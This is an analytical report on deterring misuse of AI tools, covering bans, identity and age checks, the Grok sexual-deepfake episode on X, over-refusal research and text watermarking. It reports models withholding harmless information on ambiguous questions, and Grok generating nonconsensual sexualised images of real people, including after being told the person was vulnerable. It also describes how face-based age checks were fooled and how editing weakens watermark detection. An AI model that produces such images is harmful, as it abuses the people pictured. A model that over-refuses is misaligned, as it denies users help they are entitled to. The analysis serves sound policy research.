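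Bans are a very common penalty online. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (Grimm, 2026) analysed a European Union database in which platforms reported more than 20 million account suspensions and 10 million terminations a month in the second half of 2025, most of them by Meta. A teenager who has already lost an Instagram account and opened another may not fear a ban much.

### Threatening Twitter users with suspension

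The best test of a threatened ban comes from Twitter. In July 2020, Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues (2021), in *Short of Suspension*, collected 600,000 tweets that contained words from a list of hateful terms. They then tracked 5,754 of the accounts that had posted them, all opened in 2020. Twitter suspended 59 of these accounts (about 1%) within two weeks.

The researchers picked 27 of the suspended users and found 4,327 of their followers who used hateful terms in at least 3% of their own tweets. They randomly assigned these followers to receive one of six warnings or none. Each warning was a public tweet from an account the researchers had set up, which had about 100 followers. The warning named the suspended user and told the recipient that hateful language could get them suspended too. The researchers chose followers of suspended users to make the threat believable.

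In the week after receiving a warning, people's share of hateful tweets fell by 0.7 percentage points from about 7%, a 10% reduction. The average participant posted about eight tweets a day, so the warnings prevented roughly two hateful tweets that week for every five people warned. After four weeks, there was no detectable effect.

Polite wording may have made the warnings more effective. The most effective message, quoted in NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Warnings may reduce hate speech on Twitter, new study finds* (2021), acknowledged the person's right to express themselves before mentioning suspension, and it reduced hateful language by 15 to 20%. The two messages that stressed the consequences of losing an account had the smallest effects, neither clearly different from zero. The differences between messages were too small to rank them with confidence, but they don't support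 the idea that a more severe threat works better.

Fear of suspension may not have caused the fall. Yildirim and colleagues suggest that the warnings may simply have made people think about their language, as any interruption might have done in the decoy-website trials. The warnings were also public, so some recipients may have been embarrassed in front of their followers. A control group that received a polite public tweet without the threat would have helped separate these explanations.

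The short duration is easier to explain, because recipients who kept tweeting for a month without being suspended had good reason to conclude that the threat was empty. An AI company could avoid this by following its warnings with real penalties. It could also issue the warnings in its own name, which might make them more credible, though the researchers thought that an official warning might provoke a backlash.

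The researchers had expected anonymous users to respond less, because such users would feel harder to catch, but found no evidence of this. This is weak evidence against the view that threats work only on people who feel identifiable. However, the threat was suspension, and Twitter can suspend an anonymous account as easily as a named one. The experiment doesn't show how anonymous users would respond to a threat that depends on knowing who they are, such as a call to their parents.

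### What people do after a ban

Most research on what happens after a ban concerns online communities. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) studied Reddit's closure of two hateful forums in 2015. More of the forums' members than expected stopped using Reddit. Those who stayed used at least 80% less hate speech, even though they could still post elsewhere on the site. The study couldn't show what those who left did on other websites.

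*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro et al., 2021) followed two other banned or restricted Reddit communities to their new websites. Both became less active and attracted fewer newcomers, but in one of them the remaining users' language became more hostile. *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks* (Ali et al., 2021) found that people who moved to the lightly moderated network Gab after losing accounts on Twitter or Reddit became more active and more toxic there, but had a smaller audience.

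These results suggest that bans drive away some casual participants and leave a smaller, more determined group. They probably overstate the effect of a ban from an AI tool, because a social network is harder to replace. A banned Twitter user loses followers who took years to gather. With an image generator, a new account works as well as the old one, apart from the lost history and perhaps a subscription.

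A person who has decided to misuse a tool may return immediately after a ban. The Lancaster boys opened extra email accounts just to avoid waiting between batches of pictures. On a larger scale, Anthropic found that when it banned one account in a reseller's network, a new one replaced it.

The most serious known case involved an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, who police allege killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the suspect's account the previous June for violating its usage policy but hadn't told the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI's head of global policy, O'Leary (2026), later told a Canadian minister that the suspect had used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company found this account only after the suspect's name became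 public. O'Leary promised to improve the system and wrote that OpenAI would now refer the original account to the police.

One case can't show how often people come back, and no AI provider seems to have published a repeat-offence rate. Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures don't show how many users break the rules again after a warning or how many return after a ban. Returns after a ban are hard to measure because a company can count only the returning users it recognises, so better detection would make the problem look worse.

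The effect of a warning is much easier to measure, because the user keeps the same account. A provider could randomly give first-time violators a plain refusal, a refusal with a warning, or a refusal with a one-day suspension, then compare how many made another forbidden request within three months. To look for people who switched accounts, it could also compare how many accounts in each group became inactive. Providers already collect the data needed for this comparison, and the results would be more useful than totals of banned accounts.

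### Ways of tying an account to a person

Identity binding makes it harder to return after a ban, but its forms differ greatly in how well they identify someone.

| Check | What the user does | Link to a real person | Likely ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | Enters a code from a text message | Through the phone company, if it knows the customer | A second SIM card or a friend's phone |
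| Payment card | Enters card details | Through the bank | A prepaid card or a parent's card |
| Identity document and selfie | Photographs both | Direct | Help from someone older |
| Age estimate from a face | Takes a selfie or short video | None needed | Another person's face |
| Age prediction from use | Nothing | None beyond the account | A new account with little history |
| Verified organisation | Supplies business details, or logs in through a school or employer | Through the organisation | A private account |

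Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes one of the stricter identity checks. Some users must photograph a physical, government-issued document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide their legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic may ask for verification when someone tries to use certain capabilities or during routine account checks, but it doesn't verify everyone who signs up.

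An identity check at sign-up is a one-time hurdle that doesn't slow down people who have passed it. But the check also gives them a sense of being traceable, which should continue to affect them on every later request.

The timing of the check therefore matters for impulsive users. A boy who verified his age in September faces no extra friction when he wants to make a fake nude in November. If the service instead asks for his ID the first time he tries to edit a photograph of a real person, the wish may fade before he finds his passport. Checking at that point would also spare people who use the service only for text.

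Requiring payment can also make users traceable. X relied partly on this when it limited image generation by its chatbot Grok to paying users in January 2026. The card may identify the wrong person, though, if a teenage boy uses his mother's. The company could still be right to contact her, since teenagers seem to fear trouble at home more than trouble with the police.

A school account may be the most useful way to tie coursework use to a student's identity. Students already log in under their own names, and the school can tell them that staff may review their chats and can respond to misuse within days. But a student who wants to cheat can open a private account on a phone, so the check works mainly on students who don't think of this or won't make the effort.

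### South Korea's real-name rule

From July 2007, South Korea required the largest portals and news sites to verify the identity of anyone who wanted to post a comment, typically with the person's resident registration number. Users could still appear under a pseudonym, but the website could identify them and the police could ask for that information. In 2009 the government extended the rule to sites with more than 100,000 visitors a day.

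The Korea Communications Commission reported that malicious comments fell from 13.9% of all comments to 13.0% the following year. This is a small change, and the regulator had no similar websites without the rule for comparison.

Cho, Kim and Acquisti (2012) found a larger effect in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*. Swearing and other abusive language fell by as much as 30% overall. Light users, who posted only one or two comments, changed most, while the heaviest users hardly changed. Both results can be right, because a comment can be malicious without containing a swear word, and a writer who fears being traced may choose milder words.

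The difference between light and heavy users seems to reflect how impulsive or committed they are. Someone who loses his temper over a single news story may think again if the website knows his name, whereas a habitual commenter has learned that he will usually face no consequences. But the effort of registering could produce the same pattern. It is the same for one comment as for a hundred, so some light users may have stopped commenting rather than become more polite. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same people before and after the rule, and count those who stopped posting as well as those who changed their language.

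The rule also created a large store of personal data. In July 2011, when South Korea had about 50 million people, hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, including resident registration numbers.

On 23 August 2012 South Korea's Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the real-name rule because it restricted freedom of expression without evidence of a large enough public benefit. The judges noted that illegal posts hadn't clearly decreased and that users had moved to foreign websites, which didn't have to follow the rule. They also objected that the rule kept out people without a registration number, such as foreigners, and discouraged lawful criticism by people who feared being identified. Users could already avoid the rule easily on YouTube. Google disabled uploads and comments on the site's Korean version in 2009, but Koreans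 could still post by choosing a different country in their settings.

AI tools have the same problem with foreign substitutes, and it is probably worse. A commenter who switched to a foreign site lost the Korean readers he wanted to reach, but a boy who uses a foreign nudify service gets the same picture and can still send it to his classmates.

### Age checks in AI products

Most of the recent identity checks in consumer AI concern age. In January 2026 OpenAI began rolling out software that predicts whether a ChatGPT user is under 18, using signals such as the age they gave, how long they have had the account and the times of day they use it. ChatGPT applies stricter limits to users predicted to be minors. An adult wrongly classed as a minor can get the limits removed by verifying their age through Persona, the outside company that also checks documents for Anthropic.

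OpenAI is still extending these limits. In October 2026 it announced that ChatGPT would withhold practical information about weapons from under-18s (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). It also plans for ChatGPT to respond more cautiously to anyone whose recent chats contain warning signs of violence. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI is working to apply those stricter limits to anyone it predicts is a minor, even without such signs.

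Unlike a document check, age prediction requires nothing of the user, so it adds no hurdle. It also doesn't give the company the user's name, so it does little to keep banned users from returning. But the company can use it to decide which users to refuse. This works well for impulsive teenagers, because they don't have to know a rule or fear a penalty. It adds little protection against sexual deepfakes, which a company should refuse to make for adults too.

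Even good age-prediction software will miss some minors and wrongly restrict many adults. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and that the software identifies 90% of them but also flags 5% of adults. It will flag 90 minors and 45 adults, so a third of the people it restricts will be adults, and it will miss 10 minors. OpenAI could miss fewer minors by flagging more doubtful cases, but then more adults would have to choose between a limited service and a check of their face or documents.

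Estimating age from a face has similar problems. In a 2024 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the most accurate software misjudged ages in visa photographs by about three years on average. It can therefore mistake a 16-year-old for an adult, or a 20-year-old for a minor. Some people also fool the check. When Discord introduced face scans in Britain in July 2025, users got past them by showing the camera a video game character.

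Documents are more accurate, but people have reason to worry about handing them over. In October 2025 Discord disclosed that hackers had reached a contractor's systems and might have obtained identity photographs of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to appeal against an age decision. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that Claude users had similar concerns about how their data would be stored. Anthropic promises to use the documents and selfies only to verify identity, and has an outside contractor, Persona, hold them. This limits how many copies exist, but the Discord breach also involved a contractor.

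Strict document checks also exclude some lawful users. Anthropic doesn't accept digital driving licences, student cards or temporary paper documents, so an adult who has nothing else can't pass. Others may have a passport but not want it linked to questions about an abusive partner or their sexuality. Nobody seems to have measured how many people stop asking such questions when an AI service requires identification. Limiting the check to a few risky functions, as Anthropic does, should discourage fewer people than checking everyone at sign-up.

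Age checks can also send people elsewhere. Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, studied American states that required pornography sites to verify visitors' ages. Searches for Pornhub, which complied with the laws, fell by 51%. Searches for a large competitor that didn't comply rose by 48%, and searches for virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, rose by 24%. The study measured Google searches by people of all ages, so it can't show how many teenagers gave up. In many states Pornhub complied by blocking everyone, so the result is better evidence about the effect of closing a site than about the effect of checking documents. Still, it suggests that age checks move people to other sites at least as much as they stop people from looking.

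The same is likely to happen if only the large AI companies check ages. Britain's Online Safety Act also requires age checks on sites that offer pornographic content, and in November 2025 the regulator, Ofcom, fined Itai Tech £50,000 for running a nudify service without adequate checks. The company had by then blocked visitors from the UK, which made the service harder to reach for British teenagers who didn't use a virtual private network.

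Account borrowing is harder to prevent. A 15-year-old can use an older brother's login or a chatbot on the family computer, and the company will see a verified adult. If the company bans that adult, the boy loses nothing himself, but he may have to explain to his family what he was doing. Since September 2025, OpenAI has let parents link their ChatGPT account directly to their teenager's. Parents can set limits and may receive an alert if the company thinks the teenager is at risk of self-harm, but they can't normally read the chats.

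Alerting parents when a teenager tries to make a sexual deepfake might deter some teenagers more than a ban would, because they fear their parents' reaction most. But a mistaken alert could accuse an innocent child of something shameful, and some parents would respond violently. A company could reduce both risks by warning the teenager after a first attempt and telling parents only after a second, once a member of staff had checked it. The teenager would then know that his parents would find out next time, though he could still avoid the alert by opening an account they don't know about.

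## Does refusal stop impulsive users or send them elsewhere?

A refusal works even on a user who doesn't fear his parents or the loss of his account, because the company withholds the picture. But the only obstacle to getting it elsewhere is the effort of finding a tool that complies. The largest test so far came in the winter of 2025–26, when the social network X let its chatbot Grok undress people in pictures on request and then restricted it in stages.

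### How an AI tool refuses

Developers can build in refusal before a model's release, while it is running, or both. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European nonprofit, describes both approaches. Before release, a developer can leave certain pictures out of the training data and then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of how it should respond. Once the model is in use, separate programs called classifiers can check each request before the model acts on it and each finished image before the user sees it.

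The company can also give the model standing written instructions, known as a system prompt. Grok's instructions were permissive, according to a lawsuit that Virginia filed in November 2026. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports that they included a direction to "assume good intent" and a statement that the word "girl" does not necessarily mean someone underage.

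A filter on the wording of requests takes little effort to build and is well suited to stopping impulsive users, who tend to copy what others have typed. On 7 January 2026, the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a research organisation, collected 1,625 requests to Grok for abusive images in a single hour. CIR's *Grok'd* reports that more than half used similar or repeated language, so blocking a short list of phrases would have stopped many of them.

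But a request often can't be judged by its words alone. Asking for a different outfit may be harmless for one photograph and abusive for another. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) therefore recommend checking the original photograph, the conversation and the result together before anything is posted.

All of this requires a company that controls the model. If a developer releases a model for anyone to download, nobody can see what people ask it to do on their own computers, as Mai and colleagues point out.

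### Grok on X

Making a sexual deepfake used to involve finding a tool, uploading a photograph, generating the image and posting it elsewhere. Fontana and colleagues note that Grok reduced this to one step. A user could reply to a woman's photograph on X asking Grok to change it, and Grok would post the result publicly in the same thread. X gave all its users these image tools in December 2025.

On 31 December Elon Musk, who controls X, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images from that day to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They estimated that at least 41% were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that 65% were sexualised images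 of men, women or children.

Musk and X then tried a threat, a paywall and a block within two weeks. (Sources differ by a day on some of the dates.)

| Date in January 2026 | What changed | Type of measure | What observers found afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd | Musk threatened people who used Grok to make illegal content | Consequence | About 6,700 sexualised images an hour on the 5th and 6th |
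| 8th or 9th | X limited image-making through Grok's account to paying subscribers | Friction and identity binding | Far fewer images, nearly all from verified users |
| By the 13th or 14th | Nothing that X had announced | Perhaps an unannounced filter | Under 10% of images showed people in minimal attire, down from 53% around New Year |
| 14th or 15th | X announced a block on images of real people in revealing clothing | Refusal | Grok's account ignored most requests for bikinis |

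### What followed the threat

Musk's threat of consequences didn't end the craze for sexualized Grok images. He warned that people who made illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content." Two days later, deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh began a 24-hour count of the images Grok's account was posting. She found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour, according to The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). These made up 85% of everything the account generated, according to Fortune (2026).

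It's harder to say whether Musk's threat reduced output. Oh's figures imply about 190,000 images of all kinds on 5 January, less than half the daily average of about 490,000 implied by The New York Times's count of 4.4 million in nine days. But the two counts were obtained in different ways, and the craze, which began on New Year's Eve, may have peaked before the threat. Daily counts from a single source could show whether output fell after 3 January, but not whether the threat was the reason.

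This threat was unlikely to deter many users. It covered only illegal content, and many users may have assumed that a picture of someone in a bikini was legal. Musk had helped to popularise the joke three days earlier, and on 6 January X's head of product celebrated the highest engagement in the company's history. Anyone on X could also see thousands of people making such images under their own account names with no apparent penalty, and seeing this tends to lower perceived risk.

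xAI, the Musk company that developed Grok, eventually sued some users. It accused one, a 67-year-old man in South Carolina, of using Grok to sexualise photographs of adults and children. Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* reports that he allegedly uploaded the photographs between 8 December and 18 February. If so, he continued for more than six weeks after Musk's threat. By late November the company had brought at least three federal lawsuits of this kind, very few compared with the millions of images. xAI also says it reports users to the police.

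### What the paywall did

Output fell significantly once X required a subscription to make images. Verified users made 22% of the images in AI Forensics' data before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. The requirement itself would produce that rise, because verification on X normally comes with a paid subscription.

The size of the drop would be more informative. If existing subscribers had kept producing as much as before and nobody else had subscribed, output would have dropped by 78%. A smaller drop would suggest that some people had subscribed to get the tool back, and a larger one would suggest that existing subscribers were also producing less, perhaps because the craze was passing.

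Even a 78% drop wouldn't show that the other users had stopped. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that the separate Grok app still let people generate pictures without paying. Anyone who knew about the app only had to open it.

Critics thought the paywall made things worse. Virginia argues in its lawsuit that the paywall "simply made that generation profitable." CIR accepts that selling access to abuse is offensive, but values payment because it makes users easier to trace.

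### Why the share fell before the block

X announced the block on Wednesday 14 January (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). By then the share of images showing people in minimal attire had dropped below 10%, so the announcement can't have caused the drop. X may have switched on some of the filters before announcing them, and AI Forensics interprets the drop as a sign that it did.

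The paywall could also have lowered the share by changing who was making images. Suppose only 10% of subscribers' images showed people in minimal attire even before the paywall. Subscribers made 22% of the images then, and the overall share was 53%, so the share among everyone else's images would have been about 65%. Limiting image-making to subscribers would then have cut the overall share from 53% to 10% without any filter. That gap between the groups seems large, but people who joined in for a joke may well have used Grok differently from people who paid for it.

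Another possible explanation is that the joke, by then two weeks old, had lost its novelty. Publicity may also have contributed. By 12 January, France and Britain had opened investigations, and Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok. This may have frightened some users, or persuaded the company to act before announcing that it had.

A filter probably explains much of the fall. Oh's count, which used a broader definition, suggests that sexualised images still dominated on 6 January, so most of the change seems to have happened within about a week, though a craze can fade that fast. Grok's account also went on to ignore most requests for bikinis, which points to a change in the tool. Counts of requests would help settle the question, because people would have kept asking if a filter had blocked the images, whereas fading novelty would have reduced both requests and images.

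### What Grok still produced

The block applied to Grok's public account on X. Conger and colleagues found that the account still dressed women in some other revealing clothes, and that Grok's app and website kept making sexual content in private.

Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports a test in which nine Reuters reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January (82%) and 29 of 43 in late January (67%), though the difference could be due to chance. In 31 of the 45 mid-January cases where Grok complied, the reporters had told it that the person was particularly vulnerable. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined every equivalent request.

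Grok failed to comply 24 times in these tests, but it returned a message calling the request inappropriate only seven times. In the other cases, the reporters got results such as an error message, a picture of someone else or no reply. Rival chatbots typically explained that editing someone's image without consent was wrong. An unexplained error also blocks the picture, but it teaches a teenager nothing about consent or the law, and the teenager may assume the service is broken and try again.

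Other tests found similar gaps in Grok's restrictions. Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, reports that AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok on 19 January and that the overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reports that a Verge reporter found Grok would still undress photographs of him for free. In June 2026 WIRED found dozens of sexualised images and videos made with Grok, including photorealistic fakes of famous women. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) adds that Canada's privacy commissioner had seen no evidence that the new restrictions worked.

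Fontana and colleagues did the largest study of Grok's public account after the block. They sampled about 2 million conversations on X between 19 February and 27 March 2026 and examined the roughly 50,000 in which Grok had produced an image. A vision model flagged 2,643 as possible sexual images of real people, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of them, about 3% of the conversations examined.

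The 53% and 3% figures measure different things, so they don't show that abuse fell. The earlier figure, 53%, covered anyone in minimal attire, including people who may have agreed to it, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests for sexual images that Grok had fulfilled. Because they left out requests that produced no image, their figure isn't a failure rate for the filter. They say they can't tell whether abuse rose or fell.

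Their data are more useful for showing who was still making these requests. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, about 4% of everyone in the sample who had asked for an image. Of these users, 170 appeared more than once and accounted for 56% of the cases, and nine accounts made a fifth of all cases. This roughly fits the model, in which a paywall and a filter should leave mostly committed users. But 669 users appeared only once. Some must have made other images that the sample missed, but others may have been trying it for the first time. X had limited Grok's image tools to subscribers, so these users were probably paying, and neither the cost nor the exposure of asking in public had stopped them.

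### Did refused users go elsewhere?

The start of the craze is evidence about displacement, because Grok does not seem to have mainly taken over users from other sites. During Oh's 24-hour count, the five other leading websites for sexual deepfakes averaged 79 new images an hour. Even if that means 79 each, Grok was posting about 17 times as many as all five together, so most of its users had evidently not been posting on those sites.

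Either a small amount of effort had been holding these people back, or they hadn't thought of making such images until they saw others do it. Both explanations suggest that many of them wouldn't go to much trouble to continue. But nudify apps deliver images privately, so some users may have been making them for months without being included in any public count.

No study seems to have followed people from a refusal on X to another service. The comparison of deepfake forums before and after the TAKE IT DOWN Act ended in September 2025, before X announced its block. The best available check is a later study of one of those forums, 4chan's Adult Requests board. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected the board's archived threads from 27 January to 8 March, beginning about two weeks after X's announcement, and found 24,105 fakes.

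That is about 25 an hour. Just 1% of the sexualised images Grok was producing at the time of Oh's count would have been 67 an hour, so the board can't have absorbed more than a very small share of them. The comparison is rough, because Cui and colleagues counted only explicit material and much of Grok's output showed people in swimwear.

The board is also less convenient than Grok was. Someone who doesn't know how to make a fake has to post the photograph and wait for a volunteer. A small group of active producers keeps the exchange going, and the most prolific made 780 items. Most producers use open models, so a company's refusal doesn't affect them.

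Most requests were again for ordinary people, who outnumbered celebrities by nearly three to one, and 55.8% of the fakes showed people who weren't famous. Earlier research found 4.7%, and Cui and colleagues describe a shift towards ordinary people. The change over time is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the comparison is also between 4chan and MrDeepfakes, which allowed only celebrities. Still, the result shows that a person who wants a fake of a classmate has somewhere to ask for one.

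He also has plenty of tools that will do it for him. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reports that researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps from Apple's and Google's stores. Of these, 109 (70%) let them create nonconsensual nudes, and another 16 blocked only some attempts. The apps are marketed as playful photo editors, so a teenager might have one on his phone before he thinks of misusing it. Dedicated nudify services charge as little as $0.06 an image, and according to a report cited by Mai and colleagues, they get more than 40 million unique visitors a month.

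These figures show that switching is easy, but not how many people switch. Market-research companies pay panels of people for permission to record their web browsing. Researchers could use these records to check whether, after the paywall and the block, people who had used Grok on X in early January visited nudify services more often than similar people who hadn't used it. The panels would probably include few teenagers, but an estimate for adults would still be better than anything available now.

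Another tool may also be a poor substitute for Grok. AI Forensics found that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies to other people's posts, so the victim and her followers could see the result at once. Public humiliation is a common motive for making nudified images, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026). A user who wants the picture only for himself loses nothing by switching to a private app, but one who wants to humiliate the victim publicly then has to post it himself, under his own account. Refusal on X could therefore have spared some women this kind of harassment even if many users found another way to make the images.

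### Removing the tools

If refusal fails because other tools are easy to find, the alternative is to make them harder to find. Apple and Google already prohibit nudify apps, but IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans* reports that the apps remain in their stores, as the Tech Transparency Project also found. The face-swap results suggest one reason. A store that looks for apps advertising nudity will miss an editor that is advertised for making jokes but can also undress people. To find such editors, reviewers would have to test what each app does with a photograph, as the researchers did.

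Advertising also matters, because most of the makers in Thorn's survey had learned of their tools on social media. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, promised in June 2025 to crack down on ads for nudify services, but Indicator counted more than 25,000 such ads on Meta's platforms that year. At least 4,431 of them had appeared since 4 December, and these led to only 13 websites and six apps. One of the apps had more than 100,000 downloads on Google Play.

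With so few destinations, blocking the advertisers should be easier than judging each advertisement. In another audit, Indicator found that Meta had eventually removed 85.7% of more than 11,000 such advertisements, but after they had reached millions of users. At least 5,909 of them promoted websites or publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta. Late removal does little to stop impulsive users, because an advertisement can give a boy the idea and the tool at the same time.

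Payments offer another point of control. *Don't Look at This Photograph*, an analysis by the online network research company Graphika, concludes that profit drives the services that make nonconsensual sexual images. In August 2025 the US National Association of Attorneys General asked Apple Pay and Google Pay to stop processing payments for these services. Losing a payment method slows down buyers and makes the business less profitable for its owner. Booter customers who could no longer pay with PayPal were in a similar position, and few of them switched to Bitcoin.

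Some governments have banned the services themselves. Minnesota prohibits anyone who controls a website, app or other service from letting users nudify a picture of an identifiable person, and from advertising such a service. The British ban, by contrast, depends on what the tool's maker intended. Texas's law also depends on intent. Tennessee's depends on what the tool was designed for, and covers only child sexual abuse material.

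The makers of the face-swap apps could argue that they meant them for jokes. That might be a defence in Britain, but it would be a weaker one in Minnesota, where liability depends on what the service lets people do. Minnesota exempts tools that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user, so ordinary photo-editing software stays legal. That exemption will help some committed users, but hardly anyone acting on impulse.

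A ban on tools punishes the supplier and puts an obstacle in front of the user. Punishing suppliers is more promising than threatening teenagers, because a subscription business has to plan ahead and can weigh a fine against its income. But it depends on whether authorities can reach the owner, who may live abroad. There seem to be no published figures for visits to nudify services before and after either ban, so the bans' effect on use is unknown. Minnesota would be a good place to study this, because researchers could compare visits from there with visits from neighbouring states.

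### What refusal costs other users

A filter that blocks harmful requests will also block some innocent ones that resemble them. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) measured this problem for text. They gave 14 language models 398 questions that looked harmful but had a harmless purpose. In one example, a student on a social-media marketing course asks how people impersonate a public figure online. For each question, the researchers listed harmless facts that would meet the person's real need, about 18 on average, and checked how many each model supplied.

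| What the user wrote | Share of the need met, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 11–38% |
| The question with its harmless purpose | 25–72% |
| A longer conversation in which the user explained the purpose | 37–75% |
| A longer conversation in which the user only objected, rephrased or made small talk | 15–50% |

Stating the purpose roughly doubled the useful information in the models' answers, so the models had been withholding information they could have given. But even then the best model met only 72% of the need, so caution doesn't explain the whole shortfall. The questions were also chosen because they looked harmful, and a language model wrote the follow-up messages. The results therefore show how models treat ambiguous requests, but they don't measure how often models frustrate ordinary users.

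Having to explain oneself is friction for innocent people too. Someone with a slightly embarrassing question may give up after the first refusal, just as an impulsive wrongdoer might. Zheng and colleagues also found that models with stricter initial responses gave about equally harmful answers by the end of the conversation. A flat first refusal can therefore turn away innocent users, and it has little lasting benefit against users who keep talking. For ambiguous requests, a model could ask about the purpose instead. The question would make an impulsive user pause and let an honest one explain. But the company can't check the answer, so this makes sense only where a wrong decision would do little harm.

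Few people have a legitimate reason to ask a model to undress a photograph of a real person, and a mistaken refusal does them little harm. Of the 1,526 requests that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, only 57 came from users who presented themselves as the person in the picture. A broader rule, such as X's block on real people in revealing clothing, will also stop someone retouching a holiday photograph or a shop editing pictures of its own swimwear. Those users lose some convenience, which seems minor next to the harm to a girl whose classmates are passing round a fake nude.

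Refusal can be nearly absolute for sexual images of real people because so few honest users need them, but many honest users need help with essays and code. A chatbot that refused to write essays would stop some cheating, but it would also turn away everyone who uses it legitimately for drafts, examples or practice. Code that tests a login page for weaknesses helps the person who runs the website as well as an intruder.

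## Do watermarks and AI detectors deter the person who makes the content?

A chatbot that watermarks its output can still help everyone with essays and code, but the output carries a hidden signal that a teacher or investigator might find later. The watermark doesn't slow users down, so it can prevent misuse only if they expect the signal to get them into trouble.

### How a text watermark works

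A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, and picks a token at random using those probabilities. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a scheme that changes the scores just before the model picks.

1. The software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The lists change at every step.
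2. It adds a small bonus to the score of every green token. Where several words would do, the model now picks a green one more often.
3. A detector with the same key later rebuilds the lists for a passage and counts the green tokens.

If half the vocabulary is green, a person writing without the model will use green tokens about half the time by chance. Suppose a detector checks a passage of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, and finds 130 green ones instead of the expected 100. The standard deviation of the count is the square root of 200 × 0.5 × 0.5, so

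z = (130 − 100) / √50 = 4.24

A passage without a watermark would score this high about once in 100,000 times. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that this method gives somewhat more false alarms than it should. An exact calculation for this example gives about 1 in 75,000. Repeated phrases can also mislead the detector, so *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) counts each pair of neighbouring tokens only once. Its calculation still assumes that the lists for different pairs are independent.

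Editing weakens the signal quickly. Suppose a student replaces 50 of the 200 tokens, spread evenly through the passage. Those 50 are now green only by chance, and so are the 50 that follow them, because their lists depended on the replaced tokens. The remaining 100 should include about 65 green tokens and the others about 50, for a total of 115. The z-score falls to 2.12, which ordinary human writing would reach about once in 60 passages.

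### What companies use in 2026

Large companies now use newer methods, such as SynthID-Text, which Google has used in its Gemini chatbot since 2024. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains that SynthID-Text draws several candidate tokens, uses the key to give each one a number, and runs a knockout tournament in which the higher number wins. The detector then averages the numbers across a passage. In one setting, the tournament changes only the source of the randomness, so any single answer is as likely as it would be without the watermark.

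Anthropic uses a version of the SynthID-Text watermark, and OpenAI has its own, textGrain. OpenAI tested its detector at a setting that falsely flagged 1% of unmarked passages. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. Detection fell to 17% once a quarter of the words had changed.

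Text is harder to watermark when the model has little choice of words, as in computer code. When Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on code, detection was close to chance. A watermark would therefore rarely help show that an amateur hacker's program came from a chatbot.

For images, companies also attach signed provenance data, a note in the file that records which software made or edited it. The common standard is C2PA. A screenshot removes the note, so OpenAI also puts a SynthID watermark in the image itself, which it says can be more durable (OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026)). Google says it has marked more than 100 billion images and videos with SynthID (maxrave.dev's *OpenAI adds SynthID watermarking and previews a public image verification tool*).

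| Mark | What carries it | Who can check for it | Does it name the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's SynthID-Text | Gemini's text | No public tool as of September 2026 | Not in the published method |
| Anthropic's version of SynthID-Text | Text from current Claude models, worldwide | Approved organisations, including educational ones | No, according to Anthropic |
| OpenAI's textGrain | ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, and text from developers who switch it on | Approved researchers and expert organisations | The detector doesn't |
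| OpenAI's SynthID and C2PA marks | Images; audio carries SynthID | Anyone | The public tool checks only whether OpenAI's tools made the file |
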